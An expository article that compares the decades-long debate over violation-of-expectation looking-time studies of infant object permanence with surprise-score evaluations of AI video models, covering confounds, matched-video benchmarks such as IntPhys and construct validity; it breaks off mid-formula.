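# Lessons from infant cognition debates for evaluating physical reasoning in AI

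## How physical knowledge is inferred from behavior in infants and AI models

Intuitive physics is the everyday knowledge of how objects behave, including that they persist when hidden, do not pass through each other, and fall when unsupported. Developmental psychologists have asked since the 1930s how early in life people have this knowledge, and since the late 2010s AI researchers have asked whether models trained on video have it too. Infants cannot talk and video models output numbers or images, so researchers have to infer the knowledge from behavior. AI researchers have largely copied the method that psychologists devised for infants, so the forty-year debate about what that method measures applies to their work too.

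### Searching and looking

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described six stages in how infants develop the concept of an object in *La Construction du réel chez l'enfant* (1937). Infants begin to search actively for a vanished object only at the fourth stage, at about nine months. If an adult covers an attractive toy with a cloth in front of a younger infant, the infant does not try to lift the cloth, even though it can lift and grasp. Piaget concluded that younger infants lack object permanence, the expectation that an object continues to exist while out of sight.

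Piaget knew of behavior that seemed to contradict his view. For instance, infants of four to nine months will stretch out an arm after something they have dropped. Piaget thought they were only continuing an action already under way, because infants of that age give up when the action fails. A nine-month-old whose ball has rolled behind a cushion will instead try other actions, such as lifting the cushion, pulling it aside, or groping behind it.

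*Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) raises an objection based on Piaget's own observations. To get the toy, an infant must remove the cloth so that it can grasp the toy, and Piaget had found that infants start to chain actions in this way at about nine months. Infants would therefore begin searching at that age whether they had just acquired the idea of a lasting object or had held it for half a year and lacked only the coordination. Psychologists describe this as a gap between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is showing it under the demands of a particular task. Overlooking this gap can lead to under-attribution, which is denying a subject an ability it has. The opposite mistake, over-attribution, is crediting a subject with an ability it lacks.

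In the 1960s and 1970s the psychologist T. G. R. Bower tried tasks that didn't require infants to search, such as watching whether they looked ahead to where a moving object would come out from behind a screen. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) reports that other researchers found confounds in his results, explained them in Piaget's terms or failed to reproduce them. There was still a case for a test without search, though, and Baillargeon and colleagues developed one based on looking.

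Infant laboratories already used habituation, in which the experimenter shows one thing repeatedly until the infant looks at it less, then alternates it with something new. Infants who can tell the two apart usually look longer at the new one, which is called a novelty preference. The 1985 team reasoned that infants might also look longer at an event that should be impossible. This idea led to the violation-of-expectation method, in which researchers compare responses to a possible and an impossible event and take a stronger response to the impossible one as a sign that an expectation was violated. The team's impossible event, a screen that seemed to rotate through a hidden box, tested object permanence together with solidity, the expectation that one solid object cannot pass through another.

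The infant sat on a parent's lap, facing a small stage. The parent wore glasses that blocked the view. Two observers each held down a button for as long as the infant looked at the stage. They could see the infant's face but not the stage, and they did not know the order of the test events. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two consecutive seconds, after at least four seconds of continuous looking, or when it had looked for two minutes. The experimenters repeated the habituation event until looking time on three consecutive trials had fallen by at least half from the first three, which took about seven trials on average. They then alternated the two test events, showing each up to three times, and about half the infants saw the impossible one first. The result is a difference in looking time, in seconds, between the two events.

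Many later experiments replaced full habituation with familiarization, in which infants see a display a fixed number of times, or dropped the early trials altogether. Margoni and colleagues argue that this is legitimate because early trials serve a different purpose in violation-of-expectation experiments than in novelty experiments. Novelty experiments need them to create the effect, since without them neither stimulus would be newer than the other. In violation-of-expectation experiments, they only acquaint infants with the parts of the scene, because infants already have the expectation being tested. In a 1993 experiment, the method worked with test trials alone. Infants aged four and a half months saw a gloved hand release a box either on a platform or in midair beside it. The box stayed in place in both cases, and the infants looked longer when it was in midair.

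Infants might look longer at a box in midair just because it is an interesting sight. That would be a low-level confound, a simple feature that differs between the test events and could produce the result without the claimed knowledge. To check for this, the experimenters had the hand hold on to the box in the same two positions, and the difference in looking disappeared. A cleverer control leaves the test events unchanged. Infants of five and a half months looked longer when a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen without appearing in a window that it should have filled. Other infants first saw two tall rabbits standing still, one on each side of the screen, which hinted that the trick might use two rabbits. This group looked equally at the possible and impossible events. Features of the events themselves cannot easily explain that result, although one could still argue that the extra rabbits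 changed what the infants found familiar.

A recurring worry is that infants sometimes look longer at events that resemble ones they saw earlier (a familiarity preference). If the impossible event resembles the habituation event, this preference alone could make infants look longer at it. Margoni and colleagues call such explanations non-conceptual and accept that researchers must rule them out in each experiment before claiming that infants have an expectation. They also say that their review is not neutral, and coauthor Baillargeon is one of the method's inventors.

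Even where the looking results are sound, they don't explain why infants take months longer to show the same sensitivity by reaching. *Rethinking Infant Knowledge* (Munakata, McClelland and colleagues, 1997) reports that infants first appear sensitive to hidden objects at 3.5 months but don't retrieve them until 8 months. The younger infants may fully understand that objects persist but lack the manual skill to retrieve them. Or their representation of a hidden object may start out weak and strengthen with experience, so that for some months it is strong enough to prolong looking but too weak to guide a search. If the second explanation is right, the question of whether a five-month-old "has" object permanence may not have a yes-or-no answer.

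### The surprise score

The machine version needs a model that predicts video. The model receives some frames and predicts what follows, either as pixels or as an internal representation, which is the list of numbers into which the network converts a stretch of video. The researcher then measures the distance between the prediction and what actually came next. This prediction error is called the surprise score and is the counterpart of looking time, though the name doesn't imply that the model feels anything. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested a model called V-JEPA. They computed the error over a short window, moved the window forward two frames, and repeated this until the end of the video. The video's score is either the average or the largest of these errors.

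Prediction error on its own makes a poor grade. Riochet, Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, point out that it depends on the resolution of the video, and that a model could place every object correctly and still do badly on color and texture. They therefore use the error only to force a choice within a matched set, where the possible and impossible videos are alike except for the violation. For a matched pair, Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write the score as

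S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

where E is the mean prediction error over a video. If S is above zero, the pair counts as correct. A model that knows nothing relevant should land above zero about half the time, so chance is 50%.

In a hypothetical pair of videos, a ball rolls behind a screen, and the screen drops. The ball is there in the possible video and has vanished in the impossible one.

| Video | Ball rolls in | Ball hidden | Screen drops | Afterwards | Average |
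|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Impossible | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

S is 0.57 − 0.56 = 0.01, so the pair is scored as correct. Now suppose the ball has a busy pattern that the model predicts badly, so the error when it comes back into view is 0.63 instead of 0.58. The possible video now averages 0.5725 and S is −0.0025. The pair is scored as wrong because an empty floor is easier to predict than a patterned ball, even though the model handles the vanished ball the same way as before.

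The gap in the invented example is about the size of real ones. On object-permanence videos, Garrido and colleagues report average errors of roughly 0.57 for impossible events and 0.56 for possible ones, and the errors vary between scenes by more than the difference between those averages. Pairing matters because subtracting one video's error from its twin's removes most of the effect of how hard the scene is. The small gap also means that a percentage of correct pairs can depend on very small differences in error. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) shows two pairs in which the surprise curves for the possible and impossible videos look nearly the same, and warns that accuracy computed from averages is highly sensitive to noise. Xu and Cai found something similar on a larger set by measuring the error only at the place and time of the violation. For one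 model, trained on footage from cameras worn by young children, the local and whole-video results differed on 43 of 150 pairs. One pair counted as correct with a whole-video S of 0.0007, although S at the violation itself was −0.03.

Low-level confounds also affect tests of AI models. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) rendered a sphere falling toward either a solid platform or an opening, and had it either stop at that height or continue down. Stopping is physically possible only on the platform, and continuing down only through the opening. A recent V-JEPA model had a higher average error for stopping in both settings. Testing only the opening would have suggested that the model detects physical violations, when its error was tracking the sphere's motion. *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduces a video model and reports that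 its error rises when an object teleports, but Hristov and colleagues found that a change of color that leaves the physics the same also raises the error in this model and two similar ones.

An easy precaution is to compare a trained model's score with an untrained-network baseline, the average score of networks with random weights. Garrido and colleagues tested 20 such networks. The networks averaged about 51% on one benchmark's object-permanence pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance, but 58% on another benchmark's pairs about whether objects need support. A trained model would therefore have to score above 58% on the support pairs before its performance could be credited to training. Even then, it might be relying on confounds that only a trained network can pick up.

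### Other measures of a model

Surprise scores suit models that predict video. Multimodal models, which are language models that also take images or video as input, answer in text, so testers can question them directly. Garrido and colleagues showed such models both videos of a pair and asked which one breaks the laws of physics. This question format adds its own demands. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, failed to pick a video in about 10 to 15% of cases, for instance by answering that both were plausible. The scoring treated these answers as errors, which could have hidden some competence. For a second model, Qwen2-VL, they could also examine the probabilities assigned to each answer. These were often close to 50–50, which makes the model's low score more credible.

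Some models assign a probability to a whole video, and a low probability can be treated like a large error. Riochet and colleagues compare this to testing whether a language model's scores distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Researchers can also evaluate the videos that a model generates or the actions that it plans for a robot. Planning actions is the most similar to Piaget's cloth task, since the system has to use its knowledge of the object to reach a goal. Riochet and colleagues state that their own test does not measure this ability. A system could also do very well on matched videos and still fail when it has to connect what it has learned with language.

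### Clever Hans and the validity of a test

In Berlin in 1904, a horse named Hans was famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes the experiments that settled how he did it. When shown cards with numbers on them, Hans tapped correctly 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody present did. When he wore large blinders, he was right 89% of the time if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not. His cue was a slight, involuntary jerk of the questioner's head when the taps reached the right number.

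Hans was impressively good at reading people, not at arithmetic. The earlier demonstrations could not distinguish the two because the questioner always knew the answer. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that researchers still let the person who knows the answer watch and score the response, and that studies of children often have the same problem. To avoid it, the parent wore glasses that blocked their view, and the 1985 study used uninformed observers.

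In AI testing, the cue is usually a shortcut, a regularity in the benchmark that lets a model answer correctly without the ability being tested. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, give the example of image classifiers that seemed to recognize objects as people do, but whose accuracy collapsed when images were changed in ways too small for a person to see. They warn equally about under-attribution, where a test misses an ability that is present. Dogs seemed to lack object permanence when a container carried the reward out of sight, but the container was distracting them. Language models make errors adding large numbers partly because of how they split digits into chunks, and they do much better when the researcher makes them split the digits from right to left.

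All of these are problems of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the general ability it is named after. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that the issue arises whenever a test claims to measure a quality that is not "operationally defined". Object permanence, unlike length, can't be measured directly, so researchers rely on tasks that ought to depend on it. AI benchmarks often lack evidence that they measure the ability they claim to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The review excluded benchmarks that require video, so these figures do not cover physics tests of the kind above, though there is no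 particular reason to expect those to be better.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts to AI a standard method psychologists use to gather such evidence. Scores on a test should correlate strongly with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). For example, a surprise score for object permanence should correlate more strongly with correct text answers about hidden objects than with sensitivity to color. But this comparison requires a test that has already been validated, and AI has few if any. Infant researchers had the same problem at first. When looking and searching tests led to different conclusions about five-month-olds, they had no third measure that both sides trusted.

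## The rotating-screen experiment and the dispute over what infants noticed

In the 1985 experiment, Baillargeon and colleagues used a wooden screen hinged to the floor of a small stage. The screen started flat, pointing toward the infant, then rotated 180° like a drawbridge until it lay flat on the far side, and rotated back. Twenty-one infants, on average five months and twelve days old, watched this with nothing else on the stage until they habituated. The experimenters then stood a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it after 120° and came back. In the impossible event, the screen hid the box but continued to 180°, through the space where the box stood, and when it came back the box was still there.

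The trick relied on a second, identical stage that infants could see only as a reflection in a one-way mirror. When the screen reached 120°, the experimenters switched the lights from one stage to the other, and the infants saw an identical screen go down on a stage with no box. The habituation event included the same switch, so the infants were already familiar with its slight flicker and noise when the box appeared.

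The experimenters habituated infants to the 180° turn so that an infant who forgot the box once it was out of sight should look longer at the possible event. Such an infant would see the old motion again in the impossible event and a new, shorter motion in the possible one, and infants usually prefer novelty. Instead, the infants looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of test trials, whichever event came first. *Reply to Baillargeon, Aslin, and Munakata* (Bogartz, Cashon and colleagues, 2000) gives looking times of about 25 seconds for the impossible event and about 14 for the possible one. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds expect both object permanence and solidity.

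Infants might also simply prefer watching the screen make a longer turn. To check this, the experimenters tested 22 other infants with the box beside the screen, where it blocked neither turn. These infants had no overall preference, but those who saw the 180° turn first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials, a detail critics later raised.

### Younger infants

Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment with 24 infants of about four and a half months. The screen now stopped at 112° in the possible event, and the control group saw the same two screen rotations without a box. Infants in the 1985 control may have looked equally at both rotations because they were staring at the box and ignoring the screen. Removing the box eliminated that possibility. The infants who saw the box looked at the impossible event for 29.2 seconds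 and the possible one for 17.7 seconds. Those who saw no box looked at the corresponding rotations for 15.1 and 16.2 seconds, respectively.

The result was less clear at three and a half months, when 40 infants showed no overall difference. Baillargeon then noticed that fast habituators, who had habituated within six or seven trials, behaved differently from slow habituators, who needed eight or nine or never met the criterion. Among infants who saw the box, the nine fast habituators looked at the impossible event for 23.8 seconds and the possible one for 14.7. The eleven slow habituators looked for 23.5 and 27.7 seconds, respectively.

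Splitting a sample after seeing the data can make a chance difference look like a real effect. Baillargeon therefore ran the box condition again with 24 new infants, using the same rule for the split but replacing the box with a Mr. Potato Head toy. The pattern was the same. Fast habituators looked at the impossible event for 22.0 seconds and the possible event for 14.2, while slow habituators looked for 23.2 and 26.4 seconds. This replication makes the split much more believable, but it also limits the claim about infants this young to the fast habituators, who were 21 of the 44 infants in the two box conditions.

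### A preference for motion

In the 1985 and 1987 control groups, every infant first watched the 180° turn until they lost interest. Bogartz and colleagues argue that this could have worn away an initial preference for the longer turn. Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999), in *The drawbridge phenomenon*, had tested for such a preference by leaving out habituation. Infants still looked longer at the impossible event. But in a second experiment with no box, infants also looked longer at a 180° turn than at a 112° turn, although only if they saw the 180° turn first. Rivera and colleagues concluded that the original result came from a simple preference for motion.

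This conclusion fits experiments without habituation better than it fits the 1987 results. In 1987, the infants who saw the box and the control infants had all habituated to the 180° turn, so any effect of habituation on their preference for motion was present in both groups. Yet only the infants who saw the box looked longer at the long turn, and a preference for motion alone does not explain why the box would bring that preference back. The no-box control therefore rules out this explanation for the 1987 experiment, but ruling it out for an experiment that skips habituation requires a control group that skips habituation too.

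### A preference for the familiar turn

The other rival explanation is a familiarity preference. The 1985 prediction depended on habituated infants preferring novelty, but any who still preferred the familiar 180° turn would look longer at the impossible event even if they didn't remember the box.

Hunter and Ames (1988) had described when infants behave like this. While an infant is still forming a memory of an event, it tends to look longer at that event than at a new one. Once the memory is complete, the infant loses interest and looks longer at new events. The shift is gradual, so for a period in the middle an infant looks equally at two events even though it can easily tell them apart. Infants need more exposure before they shift if they are younger or the event is more complex. A large multi-laboratory project has since tested this account directly.

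Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, designed an experiment to separate a familiarity preference from surprise. They habituated 12 infants to the 180° turn alone, 12 to the possible event and 12 to the impossible event. All 36 then saw the same four test events once each: the 180° and 120° turns, each with and without a block. The design is called crossed because most events serve as both habituation and test events.

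Their model of looking time starts from a general level of looking, L. The model adds an amount CS if the screen's turn has changed since habituation and subtracts CS if it hasn't. Likewise, it adds an amount CB if the block's presence or absence has changed and subtracts CB if it hasn't. A positive CS or CB means a preference for novelty, and a negative one means a preference for familiarity. The last term, P, represents surprise, which the model adds for an impossible event and subtracts for a possible one. For infants who habituated to the 180° turn alone, as every infant did in 1985, this gives four equations.

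| Test event | Model | Observed mean (seconds) | Fitted with P = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180°, no block | L − CS − CB − P | 11.04 | 10.63 |
| 120° with block (possible) | L + CS + CB − P | 18.71 | 18.30 |
| 180° with block (impossible) | L − CS + CB + P | 13.89 | 14.30 |
| 120°, no block | L + CS − CB − P | 14.21 | 14.62 |

The 1985 experiment had only the two events with a block. Subtracting the possible event from the impossible one gives

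(L − CS + CB + P) − (L + CS + CB − P) = 2P − 2CS

A positive result can therefore come from surprise (P above zero) or from a familiarity preference for the turn (CS below zero). The 1985 gap of about 10.7 seconds fits equally well with a P of 5.3 and no familiarity preference, or a CS of −5.3 and no surprise. Measuring more infants' looking times for those two events wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

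With P set to zero, the other three quantities follow from the observed means. L is the average of all four, about 14.5 seconds. CS is (18.71 + 14.21 − 11.04 − 13.89) ÷ 4, or 2.0 seconds, and CB is (18.71 + 13.89 − 11.04 − 14.21) ÷ 4, or 1.8 seconds. Both are positive, so these infants on average preferred a new turn and a new block. The fitted values in the last column miss the observed means by only 0.4 seconds each. (Bogartz and colleagues fitted all three groups together, so their own fitted values differ somewhat from these.)

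The two events without a block make it possible to estimate P. Adding a block lengthened looking at the 120° turn by 4.50 seconds, which equals 2CB in the model, and looking at the 180° turn by 2.85 seconds, which equals 2CB + 2P. P is therefore about −0.8 seconds, so if anything the infants looked a little less at the impossible event than their other preferences would predict. Hristov and colleagues crossed their videos for the same reason, showing a sphere that stopped or continued over either a platform or an opening.

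Across all 36 infants, adding P to the model explained almost nothing more (p = .92). Bogartz and colleagues also removed CS and CB, in case those terms had absorbed an effect of P, but P still explained nothing (p = .86).

Two other results support the same conclusion. If the impossible event surprised infants, they should have taken longer to habituate to it than to the 180° turn alone. Instead, they took fewer trials on average (6.75 against 7.50) and looked for less time in total (170 seconds against 244). The order in which infants saw a pair of events also made little difference, as we would expect if they only compare what they see with what they remember. They looked for 18.86 seconds at the impossible event after habituating to the possible one, and for 17.60 seconds at the possible event after habituating to the impossible one. In the model, surprise should make the first time longer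 than the second by 2P, so the gap of 1.3 seconds implies a P of about 0.6. The same comparison between the impossible event and the 180° turn alone (13.89 and 13.33 seconds) gives a P of about 0.3.

The model can also be applied to the 1987 experiment with four-and-a-half-month-olds, since its control group saw the two turns without a box. With the box, infants looked 14.1 seconds longer at the 180° turn and 1.5 seconds longer at the 112° turn than without it, which gives a P of 6.3 seconds. CS is about 0.6, a slight preference for novelty. A familiarity preference that works the same way with and without a box therefore cannot explain those results. The two laboratories differ in their results as well as their interpretations, since P was near zero in one and large in the other.

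### Sorting infants, and assigning them

In the crossed experiment, infants habituated to the 180° turn should have looked longer at the impossible event, as infants did in 1985. Instead, they looked at it for 13.89 seconds and at the possible event for 18.71, although the difference was not statistically significant. Bogartz and colleagues attribute this reversal to averaging across two kinds of infant. They counted an infant as having a screen novelty preference if it looked longer at the two test events with the new turn, and a familiarity preference if it looked longer at the two with the old turn. Of the 12 infants, the five with a familiarity preference looked longer at the impossible event, as in 1985, and the seven with a novelty preference looked longer at the possible one.

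This sorting is weak evidence because it is based on the same looking times it is supposed to explain. Suppose an infant has no preference for either turn but is surprised when the screen passes through the block. Its long look at the impossible event counts toward the total for the 180° turn, so the rule classifies it as preferring the familiar turn. This partly guarantees that the "familiarity" infants will look longer at the impossible event. Bogartz and colleagues defend the sorting by showing that the estimated preferences varied with infants' total looking time, which should not happen by chance alone. This suggests that infants differed in some real way, but they could have differed in how surprised they were.

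Their second experiment is better because they controlled how familiar the turn was. They randomly assigned 52 infants to see either the 180° turn or the 120° turn, with no block, for either three or seven trials. All the infants then saw the four test events. The average CS was −3.44 seconds after three trials of the 180° turn and −4.27 after three of the 120° turn. After seven trials, it was 0.61 and 3.83, respectively. More exposure removed the familiarity preference or turned it into a novelty preference, as Hunter and Ames would predict. Infants looked longer at the impossible event after three trials of the 180° turn, and longer at the possible one after seven.

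This shows that familiarity can produce the 1985 pattern, but not that it did so in 1985. The second experiment has no separate test of P either. By the equations, surprise would lower the estimate of CS by half of P for infants who first saw the 180° turn and raise it by half of P for those who first saw the 120° turn. The gap between 0.61 and 3.83 after seven trials is in the direction that surprise would produce. Bogartz and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the shorter turn being less novel than the longer one, since a 180° turn contains a 120° turn. After three trials the gap is small and in the opposite direction, so the experiment offers no consistent sign of surprise.

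The small size of the experiments also limits what the null result can show. Each group in the first experiment had 12 infants, who saw each test event once. Infants vary a great deal, and in the second experiment, estimates of CB for individual infants had a standard deviation of about 7.4 seconds, several times the group averages. A p-value of .92 means the data gave no support for a surprise effect, but with so few infants and so much variation, the experiments could have missed an effect of a second or two. An effect as large as the one in 1987 would have been hard to miss.

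### Whether familiarity explains the original result

Two other studies published alongside the crossed experiment support the familiarity account. According to Bogartz and colleagues, Schilling (2000) tested four-month-olds with varying numbers of trials. The study replicated the 1985 result, and also found that infants who first saw the screen make the shorter turn looked longer at the possible event, which now contained the familiar motion. Cashon and Cohen (2000) showed eight-month-olds computer animations for up to 20 trials and separated those who met the habituation criterion from those who did not. The critics add a 1995 report by Baillargeon, Kotovsky and Needham on six-and-a-half-month-olds. Together, the results follow the order Hunter and Ames described, with older infants shifting sooner.

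| Study | Age | Longer looking at the impossible event | Preference gone or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schilling | 4 months | After 7 trials | After 12 trials |
| Bogartz and colleagues | 5½ months | After 3 trials | After 7 trials |
| Baillargeon, Kotovsky and Needham | 6½ months | After 1 trial | After several trials |
| Cashon and Cohen | 8 months | Infants who had not habituated | Infants who had habituated |

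The 1985 experiment fits this order poorly. Its infants were also about five and a half months old, and they took 7.35 trials on average to habituate. After that many trials, the infants in the second experiment by Bogartz and colleagues had lost their familiarity preference. The critics have to suppose that most of the 1985 infants were slower. That is possible, since trials in the two experiments ended by different rules and trial counts are a rough measure of learning, but nobody measured it. The eight-month-olds are also a problem for the account. Some of them still preferred the familiar turn after as many as 20 trials, which the critics explain by noting that these infants had never habituated. Because the critics can appeal to the number of trials in one case and to the habituation criterion in another, their account is hard to disprove.

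The split between fast and slow habituators in Baillargeon's 1987 experiments can support either side. If slow habituators had not finished learning the 180° turn, they should have been the ones to prefer it, and they weren't. But they had also watched it for longer overall, about 255 seconds against 181 for the fast habituators in the first of the two experiments. Someone who thinks total exposure drives the shift to preferring novelty could therefore expect Baillargeon's result.

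The control groups are the bigger problem for the critics. If infants prefer a familiar turn, they should look longer at it with or without a box in its path, but the infants who saw no box in 1987 looked equally at both turns. Munakata made a similar point in a 2000 commentary. Bogartz and colleagues respond by citing the infants in Cashon and Cohen's study who had not habituated. Those infants looked longer at the two 180° events combined, and the difference between the two events without a block came close to significance (p < .08). This is fairly weak evidence for a claim that has to explain why 12 infants in 1987 showed no sign of the preference.

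### The replies, and flaws in the original design

In *Young infants' expectations about hidden objects*, Baillargeon (1999) responded to three broad challenges to the claim that young infants represent and reason about hidden objects. She addressed the new experiments in a further commentary in 2000. According to Bogartz and colleagues, its main points were that none of the three teams had reproduced the original procedure, that habituating infants to an impossible event confuses them, and that animations may be too impoverished for infants to interpret. Baillargeon also argued that a single explanation covering a large body of findings is better than a separate explanation for each one.

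The point about confusion matters because the crossed design depends on habituating some infants to the impossible event. Margoni and colleagues give it some support. They think early trials acquaint infants with the parts of a scene, and they count the rotating screen among the complex events that call for such trials. An infant seeing a moving screen and a block together for the first time might be too busy to notice a violation. That would explain why infants did not habituate more slowly to the impossible event, but Rivera and colleagues found that infants looked longer at it even without earlier trials. Confusion also doesn't explain the results of the other groups in the crossed experiment. The infants who habituated to the 180° turn alone had the same preparation as those in 1985, yet their average was still in the opposite direction from the 1985 result.

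Munakata suggested that the original infants had to look at the box for two seconds before the screen moved, which gave them time to form a prediction. The critics correctly replied that the 1985 experiment had no such rule, but the 1987 experiments did require infants to look at the stage for two seconds first, so that they would notice the box. This small difference in procedure could be one reason why the 1987 result was so clear and the crossed experiment found nothing.

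The critics also found flaws in the original design. In the 1985 experiment, a full cycle of the screen took 12 seconds in the impossible event and 8 in the possible one, and the box was visible for 2 seconds of each cycle. At the looking times the critics cite, infants saw the box for about 4 seconds in both events. The infants may have watched until they had seen enough of a new box, which took longer in the impossible event because the screen hid the box for longer. The control with the box beside the screen does not rule this out, because that box was always in view.

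The 1987 procedure comes close to removing that problem. With added pauses, the screen hid the box for 8 of every 10 seconds in the impossible event and 7 of every 9 in the possible one. At those rates, infants saw the box for about 5.8 seconds in the impossible event and 3.9 in the possible one, so a desire to see the box for a fixed time no longer explains the difference in looking. The critics object that the pauses created a new confound, because the screen now moved for 8 of every 10 seconds in the impossible event but only 5 of every 9 in the possible one. But infants who saw no box watched the same movements with the same pauses, and they looked equally at both.

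Their statistical objection is harder to dismiss. The 1985 analysis tested the main result with 83 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information available for estimating random variation. Bogartz and colleagues say that 21 infants provide only 20, and that pooling repeated trials from the same infants without first checking that pooling is valid makes an effect look more certain than it is. The 1987 analyses have the same problem. It does not change the differences in average looking time, but their very small p-values deserve little weight.

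The critics also emphasize the order effect. In the 1987 experiment with four-and-a-half-month-olds, infants who saw the longer turn first looked at it for an average of 24.2 seconds and at the shorter turn for 14.5. Infants who saw the shorter turn first looked at both for about 20 seconds. The critics conclude that only half of the infants in the box condition looked more at the longer turn. But those averages combine infants who saw a box with infants who did not, so they can't establish what happened in the box condition alone. Baillargeon had dismissed order effects as common in infant research and of little theoretical interest. That was too quick, given that Rivera and colleagues found a similar one.

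The two sides' views on which explanation was simpler differed more than their data did. The critics pointed out that Baillargeon's explanation also changes from study to study, with solidity in one and the height of a rabbit in another. They thought a preference for familiar or novel events was simpler, because psychologists need it anyway to explain ordinary habituation. That is a fair reason to look for such preferences first, but it can't show whether they account for a particular 11-second difference.

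### Remembering a box without believing in it

Even if the infants reacted to the box, they may not have understood object permanence. Meltzoff and Moore (1998), whose argument Bogartz and colleagues discuss, suggest that infants remember the box as something in a particular place. When the screen lies flat on the far side in the impossible event, that place is visible and the box isn't there. On this account, the infant looks longer because it notices a mismatch between its memory and what it sees now, which requires no belief about where the box was while the screen hid it.

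Neither control group excludes this explanation. Nothing disappears when the box is beside the screen, and infants who see no box have nothing to remember, so Meltzoff and Moore would predict equal looking in both groups, which is roughly what happened. Bogartz and colleagues think the explanation may be partly right but cannot be complete, because it does not account for the number of familiarization trials, which had a strong effect in their second experiment. If Meltzoff and Moore are right, the 1987 results show that infants of four and a half months remember an object for several seconds after it disappears, but the further claims about permanence and solidity need other evidence.

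Some of that evidence comes from experiments with no trials before the test events. Wang, Baillargeon and Brueckner (2004) showed four-month-olds a wide object disappearing completely behind a screen or into a container that was too narrow to hide it. The infants looked longer at these events than at ones with a wide enough screen or container. Without habituation trials, they had no chance to learn a preference for a familiar or novel event before the test. This design addresses the familiarity account for these tasks much more directly than any argument about trial counts. The infants might still have found something in the displays more attractive in itself, as Rivera and colleagues argued about the screen's longer turn, and each task needs its own control for that. The results also can't show what happened with the rotating screen in 1985.

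Newer measures have not resolved the disagreement. Bremner, Slater and colleagues (2021), in *Eye tracking provides no evidence that young infants understand path obstruction*, recorded where 47 four-month-olds looked as a ball rolled along a partly hidden path with a wall in the way. They found no sign that the infants understood the wall should stop the ball. Other researchers measure the pupil, which tends to widen when something is unexpected. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* (2020) reports expectations about hidden objects at 18 months but not at 10, in line with an earlier pupil study by Sirois and Jackson. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes the processes that drive longer looking as still "hotly debated".

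The pupil result should make both Baillargeon and her critics cautious. Most ten-month-olds can pull away a cloth to get a hidden toy, which Piaget took as the beginning of object permanence. A measure that detects nothing at this age may be missing knowledge that infants have, or it may require them to form an expectation without a goal to prompt it. The paper's use of "spontaneously" allows for the second possibility. Failure on such a test at four months is therefore weak evidence that infants lack the knowledge.

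## IntPhys and other matched-video tests for machines

In the rotating-screen experiment, the impossible event also had a longer turn and a more familiar motion than the possible one, and psychologists argued for years about which difference the infants noticed. AI researchers can avoid some of this trouble because they render their videos on a computer and control every pixel. Riochet and colleagues rendered videos this way for IntPhys, which tests whether a model can tell possible events from impossible ones. The survey *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) lists IntPhys as the earliest test it covers.

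IntPhys has three parts, which test object permanence, shape constancy (the expectation that rigid objects keep their shape), and continuity (the expectation that objects don't jump from place to place). A model may first train on about 15,000 videos that use the same objects and screens but show only possible events. It gives each test video a plausibility score, which can be its prediction error with the sign reversed.

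### Two beginnings and two endings

Each set contains four videos, which combine two beginnings with two endings. In a simple object-permanence set, one or two balls stand still, and a screen rises until it hides them completely, then drops.

| Video | Start | Screen rising | Screen up | Screen dropping | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1, possible | One ball | One, partly hidden | Screen only | One, partly hidden | One ball |
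| 2→2, possible | Two balls | Two, partly hidden | Screen only | Two, partly hidden | Two balls |
| 1→2, impossible | One ball | One, partly hidden | Screen only | Two, partly hidden | Two balls |
| 2→1, impossible | Two balls | Two, partly hidden | Screen only | One, partly hidden | One ball |

Every frame appears, pixel for pixel, equally often in possible and impossible videos. For example, one video of each kind ends with the same frame of two balls. A model therefore cannot tell the two kinds apart by processing each frame separately. It has to connect the frames from before the screen went up with those that come afterwards.

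The balance also keeps differences in how hard the scenes are to predict from affecting the score. The invented errors below illustrate this for a model that does not retain what was behind the screen and predicts two balls less accurately than one.

| Video | Error before screen | Error after screen, no memory | Average, no memory | Average, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1, possible | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
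| 2→2, possible | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1→2, impossible | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 2→1, impossible | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

For the model without memory, errors total 1.13 on the two possible videos and 1.13 on the two impossible ones. A tester who used only 1→1 and 1→2 would have credited this model with object permanence, since its error is 0.05 higher for the impossible video. But it gets the other pair wrong, with an error 0.05 higher for the possible video. The last column shows a model with memory, whose error after the screen drops is 0.04 higher if the number of balls has changed. Its errors on the impossible videos total 1.17, so it gets the set right.

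In general, the set measures

D = E(1→2) + E(2→1) − E(1→1) − E(2→2)

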